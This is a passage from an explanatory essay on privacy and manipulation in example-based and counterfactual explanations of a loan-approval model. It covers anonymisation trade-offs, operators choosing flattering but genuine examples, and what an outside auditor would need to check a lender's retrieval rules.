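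However, the model refused Ingrid, who is 26 and earns exactly that amount. It approves people with this income at ages 24 and 25 but refuses them at 26 and 27. Goethals and colleagues measure this problem by "pureness", the share of cases fitting the description that get the promised decision. Here pureness is 50%, so Lisa could do everything the explanation suggests and still be refused.

They found that grouping only the cases used in explanations gives better explanations than grouping the whole dataset first. But quality still falls as k rises, and it falls more for minorities, because the program has to use wider ranges to find enough similar people. Members of small groups may therefore have to choose between less privacy and worse explanations.

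Grouping also fails to protect people when everyone in the group has the same sensitive information. The lender could describe B and C together as "two borrowers aged 60, earning between 30,000 and 50,000 euros, who both defaulted". Nobody could tell B from C, but anyone who knew that B had borrowed from this lender would learn that B defaulted.

As a third option, the lender could add noise, a random amount, to A's debt before showing the file, so that the applicant could not learn the exact figure. But enough noise to hide the debt could turn 15,000 euros into 22,000, and the model would refuse that case (4 − 4.4 = −0.4). The program would have to run each altered case through the model and discard any that it refused.

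Differential privacy, a stricter form of noise, makes any result almost equally likely with or without a given person's record. Researchers can apply it during training or when generating counterfactuals. When applied during training, it conflicts directly with explanation by influential examples, because it keeps each person's effect small and the explanation depends on finding records that made a noticeable difference.

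Medical images are harder to anonymise than loan files, because a scan of a face or retina can identify a patient even without a name. A second network could redraw the scan to make the patient unrecognisable, but it might also remove or distort the small sign of disease that made the case useful, and a doctor might not notice. The hospital would also need to run the new image through the original model, in case the changes had altered its answer.

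The person asking for an explanation may also want privacy. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) tries to protect the applicant who makes the request, and notes that most research in this area protects the institution's model or records instead. *What If, But Privately* (2025) also addresses private retrieval. With private retrieval, an applicant could look for an approved case without giving the bank a full financial history. Some earlier search methods that hide the query return only an approximate nearest neighbour, so the applicant gets a less relevant example.

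### Accurate but flattering examples

An example can be accurate and still give a false impression, because the system's operator decides how to choose it. Dodge distinguishes three ways to select similar cases: showing every case within a fixed distance, the nearest few whatever their outcome, or the nearest few with a particular outcome. The operator also chooses the distance measure and the pool of cases to search.

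The lender could use any of the following rules to tell the refused applicant what happened to similar borrowers. Distances are on raw features except where noted in the table.

| Rule | Borrowers shown | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone within a distance of 1.5 | A | 1 of 1 |
| Everyone within a distance of 2 | A, D, E | 2 of 3 |
| Everyone within a distance of 3.5 | All six | 3 of 6 |
| The two nearest borrowers the model refuses | E and either B or C | 0 of 2 |
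| The two nearest borrowers by contributions | B and C | 0 of 2 |

Every record is genuine, yet the share of "similar borrowers" who repaid ranges from none to all, depending on the rule used to select them. Most of these rules have a reasonable justification. For instance, contributions follow the model more closely than raw features, and a larger group gives a more stable percentage. An outsider therefore can't infer bad faith from the rule alone. The danger is that the lender will try several rules and keep the one that best supports its decision.

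Selective examples can also hide a feature that the model uses. Suppose the lender is using its second model, which penalises age, and somebody accuses it of doing so. The lender could truthfully reply that the model approves F, who is 50. But F earns 60,000 euros and owes only 10,000, so the model approves F despite the penalty. Goethals also examines how and why providers might adjust explanations to their own advantage. Counterfactuals give providers many ways to do this, given the disagreement that Brughmans and colleagues found.

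Some operators could go beyond choosing among honest explanations and make the explanations themselves misleading. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) shows that a model's designer can do this with several common counterfactual methods, including the one by Wachter and colleagues. The experiments used neural networks, and the paper leaves decision trees and rule lists to later work. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) shows that influence scores can be manipulated too. It tested fairly simple classifiers and leaves attacks on large models as an open problem. Neither paper shows that companies do this.

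### What an outside checker would need

An applicant who sees one file can't tell whether the lender passed over a closer one. A checker needs access to the whole pool, including the outcomes and any files that the lender excluded. If the lender measures distance by contributions, the checker also needs the model.

The lender should fix and publish its retrieval rule before it knows which cases the rule will select. The rule has to specify the distance, the pool, the number of cases, any filter by decision or outcome, and how to break ties. On raw features, D and E are equally far from the applicant, but D repaid and E defaulted. A lender that shows the two nearest borrowers could therefore include D and report that both repaid, or include E and report that only one did.

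The checker could test whether the lender follows its rule by sending the same application repeatedly, which should return the same cases each time. The checker could also send applications that differ in one feature. Varying the age of an applicant who earns 40,000 euros and owes 21,000 would reveal the second model's age penalty, whichever examples the lender preferred to show.

Even if the rule is published, a designer could still manipulate the model itself. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* leaves open whether a designer who didn't know the auditor's explanation method could succeed. Until this is settled, it would be wise for a checker to use the published method to verify what applicants see and a second, unannounced method to examine the model.

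Privacy defences make it harder to check whether a lender has chosen its examples selectively. If the lender adds fresh noise to each example, the same query will return different cases even when the lender is honest, and a dishonest lender could blame the noise for its selections. The checker would need to know how the program generates the noise and be able to reproduce it.

Access to the full pool and unlimited queries would also let an attacker collect other people's records, so the lender can't give every applicant such access. A regulator or a court-appointed expert could do the checking in confidence, much as EU law already provides for trade secrets.

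The lender could give the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of its files and retrieval rule so that later changes can be detected. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the data, and it would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single record. The regulator would still have to compare the pool with the lender's original loan records, because the code would not show whether the lender had left out inconvenient files before computing it.
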